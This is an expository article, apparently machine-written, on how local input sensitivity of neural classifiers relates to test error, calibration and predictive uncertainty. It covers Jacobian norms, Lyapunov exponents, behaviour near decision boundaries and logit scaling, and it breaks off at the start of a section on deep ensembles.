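# How local input sensitivity relates to test error and predictive uncertainty in neural classifiers

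## Sensitivity, error and uncertainty, and how each is measured

A neural classifier is a neural network that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed list of classes. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, which contains inputs that they kept out of training and whose correct classes, or labels, they know. Once the classifier is in use, its inputs have no labels, so a hospital that runs one on new X-ray images cannot check each prediction. Test accuracy measures how often the classifier is right on average, but it does not show which predictions to trust. Kalita and Singh (2026) point out in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* that software that triages X-ray images needs a way to determine, for each image, whether its own output is good enough or a radiologist should look.

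Input sensitivity is how much a classifier's output changes when its input changes slightly. Anyone who has the network and the input can compute it, and Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) stress in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* that their measure requires no labels. If the sensitive inputs are also the ones a classifier gets wrong, its users could flag probable errors without knowing the correct answers. The definition of sensitivity does not guarantee this, because a network that gives the same output for every input has zero sensitivity but is wrong on 90% of a test set with ten equally common classes. The link between sensitivity and error therefore has to be tested by experiment, and the result depends partly on how the experimenter measures each of them.

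### A classifier small enough to work by hand

Take an invented classifier with two input numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two classes, A and B. It computes a raw score for each class, $z_A = 3x_1$ and $z_B = x_2$. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

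At the input (1, 1), the logits are 3 for class A and 1 for class B, which the softmax converts to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The classifier predicts A, the class with the larger logit. Its confidence, the probability it gives to the predicted class, is 0.88.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. Here it is the line $x_2 = 3x_1$, where the two logits are equal. The logit margin is the gap between the two largest logits. It is 2 at the input (1, 1) and zero on the boundary. A real image classifier has the same parts, but it has far more input numbers (784 for the 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits in MNIST), many layers between the input and the logits, and a curved boundary.

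### Measures of input sensitivity

The Jacobian $J$ of a network at a given input is the matrix whose entry $J_{ij}$ is the derivative of output $i$ with respect to component $j$ of the input. A small input change $\Delta x$ therefore changes the output by about $J\Delta x$. In the example, the Jacobian of the logits has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). Matrices are hard to compare across thousands of inputs, so researchers summarise each one by its size, or norm, in one of two ways.

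The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries:

$$\|J\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{ij} J_{ij}^2}$$

In the example it is $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.16. Novak and colleagues derive what this number means. Add Gaussian noise to the input, with each component independent of the others and with mean zero and a small variance $\sigma^2$. The squared length of $J\Delta x$ contains products of different noise components, which average to zero, and squares of single components, which average to $\sigma^2$. What remains is

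$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\Delta x\|^2 = \sigma^2 \|J\|_F^2$$

The Frobenius norm thus determines the mean squared change of the output under small random noise. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the mean squared change in the example's logits is 0.1. The same identity can be used to estimate the squared norm in large networks, where computing every entry of the Jacobian takes a lot of computation. An algorithm in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) does this by multiplying the Jacobian by a handful of random Gaussian vectors and averaging the squared lengths of the results, which requires one forward pass per vector.

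The other summary is the largest singular value, $\Lambda_1$, which is the greatest factor by which the Jacobian stretches any input change. In the example, $\Lambda_1$ is 3, and changing $x_1$ alone produces this stretch. A step of length 0.1 along $x_1$ moves the logits by 0.3, whereas a step of the same length along $x_2$ moves them by 0.1.

Average-case and worst-case sensitivity can differ greatly when the input has many dimensions. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared singular values, and a network with ten logits has at most ten nonzero singular values. On MNIST, which has 784 input dimensions, random noise of a given length typically moves the logits only 4% to 11% as much as the worst change of that length, because nearly all of the noise falls in directions that don't affect the logits. The Frobenius and spectral norms can also rank inputs differently. An input whose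 Jacobian has singular values 3 and 0 is more sensitive in the worst case than one with 2.5 and 2.5, but less sensitive on average (the Frobenius norms are 3 and 3.54).

Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, take their measure from the theory of chaotic systems, where a Lyapunov exponent is the rate at which two nearby starting points drift apart. They treat the layers of a network as steps in time. The maximal finite-time Lyapunov exponent of a network with $L$ layers is

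$$\lambda_1 = \frac{1}{L} \log \Lambda_1$$

Their MNIST network has 16 hidden layers, so an exponent of 0.1 means that the network amplifies small input changes by up to about fivefold, and an exponent of −0.1 means that it shrinks every small change to about a fifth of its size or less. Within one network, the exponent ranks inputs in the same order as the largest singular value, but the two rankings may differ when inputs are compared across networks of different depth, because the exponent's formula divides by $L$.

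It also matters which layer's output is differentiated. Storm and colleagues take the Jacobian at the last hidden layer, before the logits. Novak and colleagues take it at the probabilities, and report that the Jacobian norm of the logits was less predictive of test performance. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that the softmax changes the probabilities by at most half as much as the logits change, correcting earlier papers that gave the limit as 1 rather than 1/2.

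That limit is an example of a Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs in a region. It extends the worst case from a single point to a whole neighbourhood, but computing it exactly for a neural network is NP-hard (no known method does so efficiently in general). Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, instead compute upper bounds that approach the Jacobian norm at the centre of the region as the region shrinks.

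A derivative measures how much the output changes under an infinitesimal input change, not whether the predicted class changes. Two further measures use finite changes and take the predicted class into account. Adversarial distance is the size of the smallest input change found that alters the prediction, so a short distance means high sensitivity. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, measure it with the Carlini-Wagner attack, an optimisation procedure that searches for such a change. The search can miss a nearer boundary, so the distance it finds is an upper limit on the true distance. In the example, the nearest boundary point to (1, 1) is (0.4, 1.2), at a distance of 0.63, which equals the logit margin, 2, divided by the slope of the difference between the logits, $\sqrt{10}$. Adversarial distance therefore depends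 on both how steep the network is at an input and how large a lead the predicted class has there, whereas a Jacobian norm of the logits measures only the steepness.

The remaining measure is the rate at which random noise changes the prediction. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, define its complement, the probability that the predicted class stays the same under Gaussian noise of a chosen strength $\sigma$. To show how this differs from adversarial distance, they compare an input whose neighbourhood is 99% correctly classified with one whose neighbourhood is only 1% correctly classified. A test that only checks whether some harmful change exists in the neighbourhood gives the same result for both. Estimating the rate by direct sampling required around 10,000 noisy copies of each image. They avoid most of that computation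 by replacing the network with a linear approximation, for which an exact formula exists. With two classes, the probability that the prediction stays the same is the standard normal distribution function evaluated at the distance to the boundary divided by $\sigma$. For the input (1, 1) and $\sigma = 0.5$, the formula gives 90%, so the noise changes about one prediction in ten. Kalita and Singh use a similar measure with everyday distortions instead of pure noise. They apply six mild operations, including a rotation, a blur and JPEG compression, and measure the share that leave the predicted class unchanged.

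The choice of measure can decide which input counts as the sensitive one. The classifier of the example puts both (1, 1) and (3, 3) in class A:

| Measure | Input (1, 1) | Input (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm, Jacobian of the logits | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Largest singular value, Jacobian of the logits | 3 | 3 |
| Frobenius norm, Jacobian of the probabilities | 0.47 | 0.011 |
| Adversarial distance | 0.63 | 1.90 |
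| Predictions changed by noise with σ = 0.5 | 10% | under 0.01% |

The logits are equally sensitive to small changes in either input, but the probabilities are more than forty times as sensitive at the first input as at the second, because the softmax is nearly flat where one logit is much larger than the others.

### Measures of error and uncertainty

The misclassification rate is the share of test inputs, or of some group of them, that a classifier assigns to the wrong class. The three networks that Qin and colleagues studied had misclassification rates of 8.6% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), 20.8% on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes) and 22.3% on ImageNet (a much larger photograph collection).

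For a whole network, many studies report the generalization gap, training accuracy minus test accuracy, instead of the test misclassification rate. A network with 100% training accuracy and 60% test accuracy has a gap of 40 percentage points. Novak and colleagues included, with few exceptions, only networks that had reached 100% training accuracy, for which the gap equals the misclassification rate. For other networks, the two can differ greatly. A network that has learned nothing and is right 10% of the time on both sets has a gap of zero but a misclassification rate of 90%.

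Whether a single prediction is right or wrong is a coarse measure of error. Cross-entropy loss is finer, because it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. At (1, 1), the loss is 0.13 if the correct class is A and 2.13 if it is B. A few very confident mistakes can dominate the average loss, so it does not always move with the misclassification rate. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. During part of training, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its cross-entropy on the test set got worse. A correlation between sensitivity and cross-entropy therefore does not prove that sensitivity correlates with mistakes.

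Uncertainty measures leave out the correct class altogether and use only the probabilities. Confidence is the simplest. The entropy of one network's output takes in all the classes:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1 and highest when all classes are equally probable, at 0.69 for two classes and 2.30 for ten. At (1, 1) it is 0.37. Entropy and confidence rank inputs the same way when there are two classes, but may rank them differently when there are three. For example, the probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same confidence but entropies of 0.67 and 0.95. Many studies compute the entropy from probabilities averaged over several networks, which changes what it measures.

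Whether anyone should believe a stated confidence is a question of calibration, the agreement between confidence and the share of predictions that are correct. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, a calibrated classifier gets 80 right. Guo and colleagues measure departures from this with the expected calibration error, for which they sort the predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, take the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the differences, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it:

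$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose 600 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and another 400 have an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.07. Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of 2017 were much more confident than they were accurate. But *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) identifies some later families of networks that are both highly accurate and well calibrated.

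A well-calibrated classifier can also be inaccurate, or have confidences that do not help find its errors. *Regularising Deep Networks with Deep Generative Models* (2019) notes that uniform random guessing has a calibration error close to zero on a test set with equally common classes. A classifier that assigns a confidence of 0.8 to every prediction and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot help identify which predictions are wrong.

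### How studies report an association

Many studies of single inputs show a binned curve. Qin and colleagues rank the test inputs by adversarial distance, divide them into ten equal groups, and plot each group's accuracy and average confidence. Such a curve is easy to read, but it can be steep even when sensitivity detects errors poorly. For example, if the 500 most sensitive of 10,000 test inputs have a misclassification rate of 20% and the rest have a rate of 1%, the rate differs twentyfold between the two groups. Yet flagging those 500 inputs catches only 100 of the 195 errors, and the other 400 flags fall on correct predictions.

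Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. If four networks have sensitivity ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and error ranks 1, 3, 2, 4, the Spearman correlation is 0.8. Rank correlation ignores the size of the differences, which is convenient when Jacobian norms span several orders of magnitude.

To measure how well sensitivity separates wrong predictions from right ones, Kalita and Singh, among others, report the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher sensitivity than a randomly chosen correct prediction, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if two errors have sensitivities 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct predictions have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the error has the higher sensitivity in five of the six pairs, so the area is 0.83. The area does not depend on how common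 errors are, so there can still be many false alarms at a high value when errors are rare.

All of these statistics can describe a set of networks, with one sensitivity and one error rate for each, or the inputs of a single network. A relationship at one level does not imply a relationship at the other. Suppose three networks have Jacobian norms of 1, 2 and 3, each the same at every input, and misclassification rates of 5%, 10% and 15%. The norm and the error rate are perfectly correlated across the networks, but within each network the norm cannot help identify errors because it never varies. Conversely, suppose we copy a network whose errors all fall among its most sensitive inputs, multiplying every logit by 2, 5 or 10. The copies predict the same classes as the original, so they make the same mistakes, but the Jacobian norm of their logits is 2, 5 or 10 times as large. Sensitivity then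 helps identify errors within each copy but is unrelated to the error rate across the copies.

A developer choosing among trained networks can use a correlation across networks, but the hospital with its X-ray images needs one across inputs. Novak and colleagues examined both in separate experiments, using the same Jacobian norm of the probabilities. Across networks, they report a strong relationship between this norm and the generalization gap. Across individual test inputs, the relationship was less consistent. The inputs with the very highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some other misclassified inputs had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones.

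## What theory predicts about sensitivity near a decision boundary

Part of the link between sensitivity, error and uncertainty comes from the softmax. It makes the probabilities change fastest where a classifier is undecided, which is also where a classifier with accurate probabilities is wrong most often. Experiments on networks with a softmax output will therefore tend to find that the three quantities rise and fall together. How closely they do depends on the number of classes, the layer at which researchers take the Jacobian, the training loss and the scale of the logits. In some cases theory predicts no relationship, or a reversed one.

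### The two-class case

Take a classifier with two classes, A and B. Let $r$ be an input's distance from the decision boundary, positive on A's side and negative on B's. Suppose that the gap between the two logits is proportional to this distance, so that $z_A - z_B = \alpha r$ for some constant $\alpha$. (The small classifier worked by hand above has this form, with $\alpha = \sqrt{10}$.) With two classes the softmax depends only on the gap, so researchers often treat the gap as the classifier's single logit. The probability of class A is

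$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha r}}$$

Differentiating this with respect to the logit gives $e^{-\alpha r}/(1+e^{-\alpha r})^2$, which is $p$ multiplied by $1-p$. The chain rule adds a factor of $\alpha$:

$$\frac{dp}{dr} = \alpha\, p\,(1-p)$$

A step parallel to the boundary leaves $r$, and therefore $p$, unchanged. The slope across the boundary is therefore the largest singular value of the Jacobian of $p$. It peaks at $\alpha/4$ on the boundary, where $p = 1/2$, and falls off equally on both sides.

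Now suppose that $p$ is also the true probability of class A, so that a share $p$ of all inputs with these features really belong to A. Even the best possible classifier is then wrong with probability $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is smaller. For $\alpha = 2$ the values are:

| Distance $r$ | Probability of A | Slope of the probability | Error of the best possible classifier | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
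| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.035 | 0.018 | 0.09 |

The last three columns must fall together. If $e$ is the error, the slope is $\alpha e(1-e)$ and the entropy is $-e\log e - (1-e)\log(1-e)$, and both increase as $e$ goes from 0 to 1/2. For this classifier, the slope therefore has a rank correlation of exactly 1 with both the probability of error and the entropy. Ranking the inputs from lowest to highest confidence gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest slope. So when a study measures the sensitivity of the output probabilities, part of any correlation it finds comes from the formula for the slope.

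Slope is a more reliable guide to entropy than to error. Slope and entropy both depend only on $p$ here, so they rise and fall together even if $p$ is wrong, but slope tracks error only if $p$ is close to the truth. Suppose training has put the boundary one unit from its correct position, so that the two classes are actually equally probable at $r = 1$. The inputs at $r = 1$ and $r = -1$ have the same slope, 0.21, and the same entropy, 0.37, but the classifier is wrong on 50% of the inputs at $r = 1$ and only 2% of those at $r = -1$.

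### When the logit is proportional to distance

Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, prove that this simple form of the logit follows from a standard statistical model. They assume that the two classes are equally common and that the inputs of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of class A are then

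$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\|x-\mu_B\|^2 - \|x-\mu_A\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the class means. The squared terms in $x$ cancel, which leaves $\alpha r$, with $\alpha$ equal to the distance between the means divided by $\sigma^2$. If the means are 2 apart and $\sigma$ is 1, then $\alpha$ is 2, and the input at $r = 1$ in the table could be the exact centre of class A.

The proof also assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities and that training reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy over the whole population of inputs, not just a finite sample. At each input, only the true probability minimizes the expected cross-entropy, so a network trained this well must output the true probabilities. Under these conditions, the sensitivity of the probabilities is highest exactly on the boundary, and the most sensitive direction is perpendicular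 to it. The maximal finite-time Lyapunov exponent also peaks on the boundary. Panahi and colleagues extend the result to curved boundaries, provided the log odds near the boundary are still proportional to the distance from it.

To check the theorem, they trained a network with two inputs and four hidden units on 20,000 samples from two Gaussian classes. Its sensitivity peaked at 0.507, against a predicted 0.5, and its average profile across the boundary had a correlation of 0.998 with the formula. The learned boundary lay 0.02 units from the true one on average. The agreement is good, but the test is easy. With at most 17 adjustable parameters, the network had more than a thousand training samples for each, so its probabilities came very close to the true ones (a mean squared error of 0.00006). Image classifiers, by contrast, often have more parameters than training images.

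The prediction that sensitivity peaks at the decision boundary also depends on the assumption that the classes have equal spread. Suppose the input is a single number $x$ and two equally common classes are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for class A and 2 for class B. The log odds of A are then $0.69 - 0.375x^2$, which puts the boundaries at $x = \pm 1.36$. At $x = 1.36$, the slope of the probability of A has a magnitude of 0.25, and the best possible classifier is wrong half the time. At $x = 2$, the magnitude rises to 0.32, although the error drops to 31%. Sensitivity peaks away from the boundary because the logit gets steeper with distance from zero.

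### Sensitivity and loss at a single input

Novak and colleagues derive a similar formula without assuming anything about how the inputs are distributed. They relate the Jacobian norm of the probabilities to the cross-entropy loss at one input, for a classifier with $n$ classes. Let $p_y$ be the probability of the correct class, and let $\nabla$ denote the vector of derivatives with respect to the input. Differentiating the softmax gives

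$$\nabla p_y = p_y\Bigl(\nabla z_y - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j\Bigr)$$

Novak and colleagues then write the squared length of this vector as

$$\|\nabla p_y\|^2 = p_y^2\Bigl[(1-p_y)^2\|\nabla z_y\|^2 + \sum_{j\neq y} p_j^2\|\nabla z_j\|^2\Bigr]$$

This formula omits the dot products between different logits' gradients, so it is not exact in general. It is exact if the gradients are perpendicular, as in the classifier worked by hand. With two classes, the omission affects only the constant in front. For example, if the two gradients are equal and opposite, the true norm is $\sqrt{2}$ times the formula's value.

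Novak and colleagues' main assumption is that $\|\nabla z_j\|^2$ is roughly the same number, $M$, for every logit and every input. They justify it with the theory of infinitely wide networks with fully Bayesian training. In that setting, the entries of the logit Jacobian are draws from a Gaussian process (a random function whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian), and a sum of many squared draws should be close to a constant. They call the assumption plausible for real networks, which have finite width and ordinary training, but do not prove it.

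Only the probabilities of the wrong classes remain to be dealt with. These sum to $1-p_y$. The sum of their squares is smallest, at $(1-p_y)^2/(n-1)$, when all the wrong classes are equally probable, and largest, at $(1-p_y)^2$, when one wrong class takes everything. With $p_y = e^{-l}$, where $l$ is the cross-entropy loss, the result is a pair of approximate bounds:

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{nM}{n-1}}\; e^{-l}(1-e^{-l}) \;\lesssim\; \|\nabla p_y\| \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{2M}\; e^{-l}(1-e^{-l})$$

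For ten classes, the upper bound is only about a third higher than the lower one, so the loss almost determines the norm. Novak and colleagues tested this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using one network that had classified its whole training set correctly. They found that the norm was closely related to the loss, as the bounds predict.

The factor $e^{-l}(1-e^{-l})$ is $p_y(1-p_y)$ again. It is zero when the loss is zero, rises to 1/4 at a loss of 0.69, where the correct class has probability 1/2, and then falls towards zero. The factor is 0.0099 both when the correct class has probability 0.99 (a loss of 0.01) and when it has probability 0.01 (a loss of 4.6). Confident errors therefore have low sensitivity, which would explain why Novak and colleagues measured very small norms on some misclassified images.

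All of this concerns the probability of the correct class, which nobody knows once the classifier is in use. What a user can compute is the norm of the full Jacobian, over all $n$ probabilities. This is at least as large as $\|\nabla p_y\|$, so the derivation gives a lower bound on it but no upper bound. Novak and colleagues work out an approximation for the case in which all the wrong classes are equally probable:

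$$\|J\|_F \approx \frac{\sqrt{M}}{n-1}\,(1-e^{-l})\sqrt{n^2e^{-2l} + n - 2}$$

With ten classes, this levels off at about $0.31\sqrt{M}$ at high loss and never returns to zero. An input whose correct class has probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, however the remaining probability is divided. If a single wrong class has the remaining 0.99, the full norm (with perpendicular gradients) is about $0.02\sqrt{M}$. If nine wrong classes have 0.11 each, the norm is about sixteen times as large. High loss therefore goes with low sensitivity only if the classifier is confident. An input with probability 0.99 on the correct class and 0.01 on one wrong class also has a norm of about $0.02\sqrt{M}$, so the norm cannot be used to distinguish a confident mistake from a confident correct answer.

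The same problem arises far from the boundary. A logit of the form $\alpha r$ keeps growing with distance, so the classifier becomes more confident and less sensitive even where it had no training data and may be wrong.

### Three or more classes

A two-class classifier is least certain at its decision boundary. With three classes, uncertainty varies along the boundary, because two classes may be tied with probabilities of nearly 1/2 each, or all three may have probabilities close to 1/3.

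Panahi and colleagues study this case with equally common Gaussian classes of equal spread whose means are all the same distance $d$ apart, so that three means form an equilateral triangle. They again assume that training recovers the true probabilities. The largest singular value of the Jacobian of the probabilities is then

$$\Lambda_1 = \frac{d}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma^2}\; g(p)$$

where $g(p)$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix $\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top$. This matrix is the derivative of the softmax with respect to the logits, and its largest eigenvalue is the greatest factor by which it stretches any small change in them.

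On the boundary between A and B, the three probabilities are $a$, $a$ and $1-2a$, and $g(p)$ is $a$. The value of $a$ is 1/3 where all three regions meet and approaches 1/2 far out along the boundary, where class C has almost no probability. The best possible classifier has an error of $1-a$ at each point on the boundary, so error falls as sensitivity rises. Moving outwards from the meeting point increases the largest singular value by half, while the error falls from 67% to 50%.

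The behaviour across the boundary is more surprising. Let $s$ be the distance from a boundary point, measured perpendicular to the boundary, and let $t = ds/(2\sigma^2)$. For small $t$, Panahi and colleagues show that

$$g \approx a + \frac{a}{2}\,\psi\, t^2, \qquad \psi = \frac{2 - 3a - 6a^2}{3a - 1}$$

The sign of $\psi$ changes at $a = (\sqrt{57}-3)/12$, or about 0.379. Above this value, $\psi$ is negative and the boundary is a local maximum of sensitivity, as in the two-class case. Below it, $\psi$ is positive and the boundary is a local minimum, so sensitivity increases as an input moves away from it on either side. In both cases, the most sensitive direction is perpendicular to the boundary. According to Panahi and colleagues, nobody had previously reported such a minimum, even from experiments.

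The reason is that the probabilities near the meeting point are almost equally sensitive in two perpendicular directions. A step off the boundary makes the two unequal, with the larger sensitivity growing and the smaller one shrinking. For a numerical example, let the means be 2 apart with $\sigma = 1$, and start at a boundary point with probabilities 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. Half a unit towards A, the probabilities are 0.53, 0.19 and 0.28:

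| | On the boundary | Half a unit towards A |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the best possible classifier | 65% | 47% |
| Entropy | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Largest singular value, Jacobian of the probabilities | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Frobenius norm, Jacobian of the probabilities | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The largest singular value measures worst-case sensitivity. In this example it is higher for the input with lower error and entropy, so it ranks the two inputs in the wrong order. The Frobenius norm, which combines both directions, ranks them correctly.

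For their numerical check, Panahi and colleagues trained another network with four hidden units on 21,000 samples from three classes. Across a grid of about 100,000 points, its sensitivity correlated with the exact values at 0.988. As the theorem predicts, sensitivity had a local minimum on the boundary where $a$ was 0.35 and a local maximum where $a$ was 0.40.

How much this matters for real classifiers depends on how often three or more classes are nearly tied. In the example with means 2 apart, the minimum occurs only at boundary points within about 0.26 units of the meeting point. The two-class result holds along the rest of the boundary. A classifier with a hundred similar classes could have many more near-ties, but the theorem covers only classes that are all equally far apart, and real image classes are not.

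### Logits and hidden layers

The peak at the boundary comes from the factor $p(1-p)$, which the softmax introduces, so the sensitivity of the logits need not peak there. For two Gaussian classes, Panahi and colleagues prove that training with cross-entropy gives the logit $\alpha r$, whose slope is $\alpha$ everywhere. With $\alpha = 2$, the slope is 2 at all three distances in the first table, although the error falls from 50% to 2%. In this model, the sensitivity of the logits does not help predict which inputs the classifier will get wrong.

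Training with squared error restores the peak in slope at the boundary. If developers label the classes +1 and −1 and train the raw output to match the labels, the best possible output at each input is the average label there, $2p-1$. Its slope is $2\alpha p(1-p)$, or 1.00, 0.42 and 0.07 at the three distances. Both classifiers make the same predictions, but their slopes differ because the output trained with squared error is a rescaled probability and the one trained with cross-entropy is a log odds.

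The constant slope also fits the assumption behind the bounds of Novak and colleagues that the logit gradients have about the same length everywhere. The more closely a real network meets this assumption, the less the Jacobian norm of its logits should help rank its inputs.

Hidden layers come before the logits, and sensitivity there is even less tied to the boundary. Panahi and colleagues show this with a small invented network. It has two inputs, but only $x_1$ matters, and the decision boundary is the line $x_1 = 0$. The two hidden units and the logit are

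$$h_1 = \tanh(x_1), \qquad h_2 = \tanh\bigl(2(x_1 - 1)\bigr), \qquad z = h_1$$

The logit does not depend on $h_2$, so $h_2$ does not affect predictions. But the hidden layer's Jacobian includes $h_2$, which is steepest at $x_1 = 1$. On the boundary, the logit has a sensitivity of 1 and the hidden layer has a sensitivity of 1.01. At $x_1 = 1$, the logit's sensitivity has fallen to 0.42, while the hidden layer's has risen to 2.04. Using the hidden layer's peak sensitivity to locate the boundary would therefore misplace it by about one unit.

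This matters for experiments that take the Jacobian at a hidden layer, as Storm and colleagues did. They found ridges of high Lyapunov exponents along decision boundaries, both in a two-dimensional toy problem and on MNIST. Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, found that the ridges coincided with the boundaries in neural ODEs, whose internal state changes continuously instead of layer by layer. Early in this process, the models straightened a curved boundary, and later they pushed the classes further apart. Both results are compatible with the counterexample, but they are facts about those particular trained networks. The definition of a classifier doesn't guarantee ridges, so each new network has to be checked for them.

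Panahi and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees a ridge in the hidden layer. At every input off the boundary, the sensitivity of the whole hidden layer must be lower than its sensitivity at the nearest boundary point, counting at that point only the changes that affect the logit. Ordinary training does not always produce a network that meets this condition. Panahi and colleagues trained a small network with cross-entropy alone on the two-moons dataset, two interlocking crescents of points. The hidden layer was more sensitive at 924 of the 4,813 test points (19%) than at the nearest boundary points.

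They then took a copy of the network from partway through training and trained it further with additional penalties. One penalised hidden sensitivity that did not affect the logit, and another penalised sensitivity that failed to decrease away from the boundary. Afterwards, only 6 points were more sensitive than the boundary. Test accuracy was 96.96%, against 96.94% for the network trained with cross-entropy alone. Two networks can therefore be about equally accurate on the same data while one has a clear ridge of hidden sensitivity at its boundary and the other has many exceptions, and a developer could give a network a cleaner ridge without making it more accurate.

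### The scale of the logits

Multiplying the logits in the two-class example by 5 raises $\alpha$ from 2 to 10 without changing any prediction. At $r = 1$, the probability of A rises from 0.88 to 0.99995, the slope falls from 0.21 to about 0.0005, and the entropy falls from 0.37 to about 0.0005. The classifier is still wrong on 12% of the inputs at this distance, so its low sensitivity and low entropy are now misleading.

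Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove a general result about the entropy for any number of classes. If $\beta$ is the positive number that multiplies all the logits, the entropy $H$ changes with $\beta$ at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta\,\text{Var}(z)$$

where $\text{Var}(z)$ is the variance of the logits when each is weighted by its class's probability. A variance is never negative, so a larger scale can only lower the entropy (or leave it unchanged, if all the logits are equal). Mattei and Loureiro also prove that no other linear transformation of the logits leaves every prediction unchanged, apart from ones that have the same effect on the probabilities.

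Multiplying the logits by 5 raises the slope within about 0.3 units of the boundary, from 0.5 to 2.5 on the boundary itself, and lowers it everywhere else. The slope still decreases steadily with distance from the boundary, so the order of the inputs by slope doesn't change. However, two classifiers can have very different slopes at the same input merely because their logit scales differ.

Averaging over many inputs removes much of this effect when the measure uses the probabilities. If the inputs come from two Gaussian classes with means 2 apart and $\sigma = 1$, the average slope of the probability is 0.22 before the multiplication and 0.24 after it. The probability has to rise from 0 to 1 across the boundary at any scale, so a larger scale only narrows the band where it rises. The average slope of the logit has no such limit and increases from 2 to 10. This may partly explain why Novak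 and colleagues found the Jacobian norm of the logits less predictive of test performance than that of the probabilities.

After training, developers can correct the scale with temperature scaling, choosing the $\beta$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on a separate set of labelled inputs. In the example, $\beta = 0.2$ would restore the true probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro prove that there is exactly one best value as long as the classifier gets at least one of those inputs wrong. If it gets them all right, the cross-entropy keeps falling as $\beta$ grows, so no finite value is best.

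The same thing happens during training to a network that classifies its whole training set correctly. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) analyse this for a two-class linear classifier with at least as many effective parameters as training examples. The logit is $w^\top x$, where $w$ is the weight vector, so the length of $w$ corresponds to $\alpha$. As training continues, the direction of $w$ converges but its length grows without limit, so the slope of the probability goes to zero at every fixed input off the final boundary. Wu and colleagues prove that when the labels are noisy, the classifier's probabilities do not converge to the true ones as training continues.

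The theorems of Panahi and colleagues assume that this gap is zero. Stopping training early can bring the probabilities close to the true ones given enough data, but the stopping time in the proof of Wu and colleagues depends on the true weights, which a developer doesn't know. Their results are for linear classifiers, and neural networks may behave differently. Still, most of the networks that Novak and colleagues compared had reached 100% training accuracy, where the linear theory gives the least reason to expect correct probabilities. A classifier with incorrect probabilities would still have its steepest slope at its own boundary, since $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 1/2$ for any scale, but a small slope would no longer imply a small chance of error.

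## How ensembles estimate predictive uncertainty

A network that classifies its whole training set correctly may still give probabilities far from the true ones, which makes the entropy computed from them misleading. Deep ensembles check for this by training the network several times from different random starting weights, and they use the differences between the resulting predictions to estimate uncertainty. If one network gives class A a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.2 for the same input, at least one of them must be far from the true probability, and a user can see this without knowing the label.

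### Training and averaging

Developers had long averaged the outputs of several networks to gain accuracy. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed doing it to measure uncertainty. For classification, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose one network design and give $M$ copies of it different random starting weights.
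2. Train each copy separately on the whole training set, with the examples in a different random order.
3. For a new input, compute the softmax probabilities $p_m$ of every copy $m$ and average them: $\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m$.
4. Take the entropy of the average, $H(\bar p)$. This is the predictive entropy.

If three networks in a two-class problem give class A probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the average is 0.7 and the predictive entropy is 0.61 nats.

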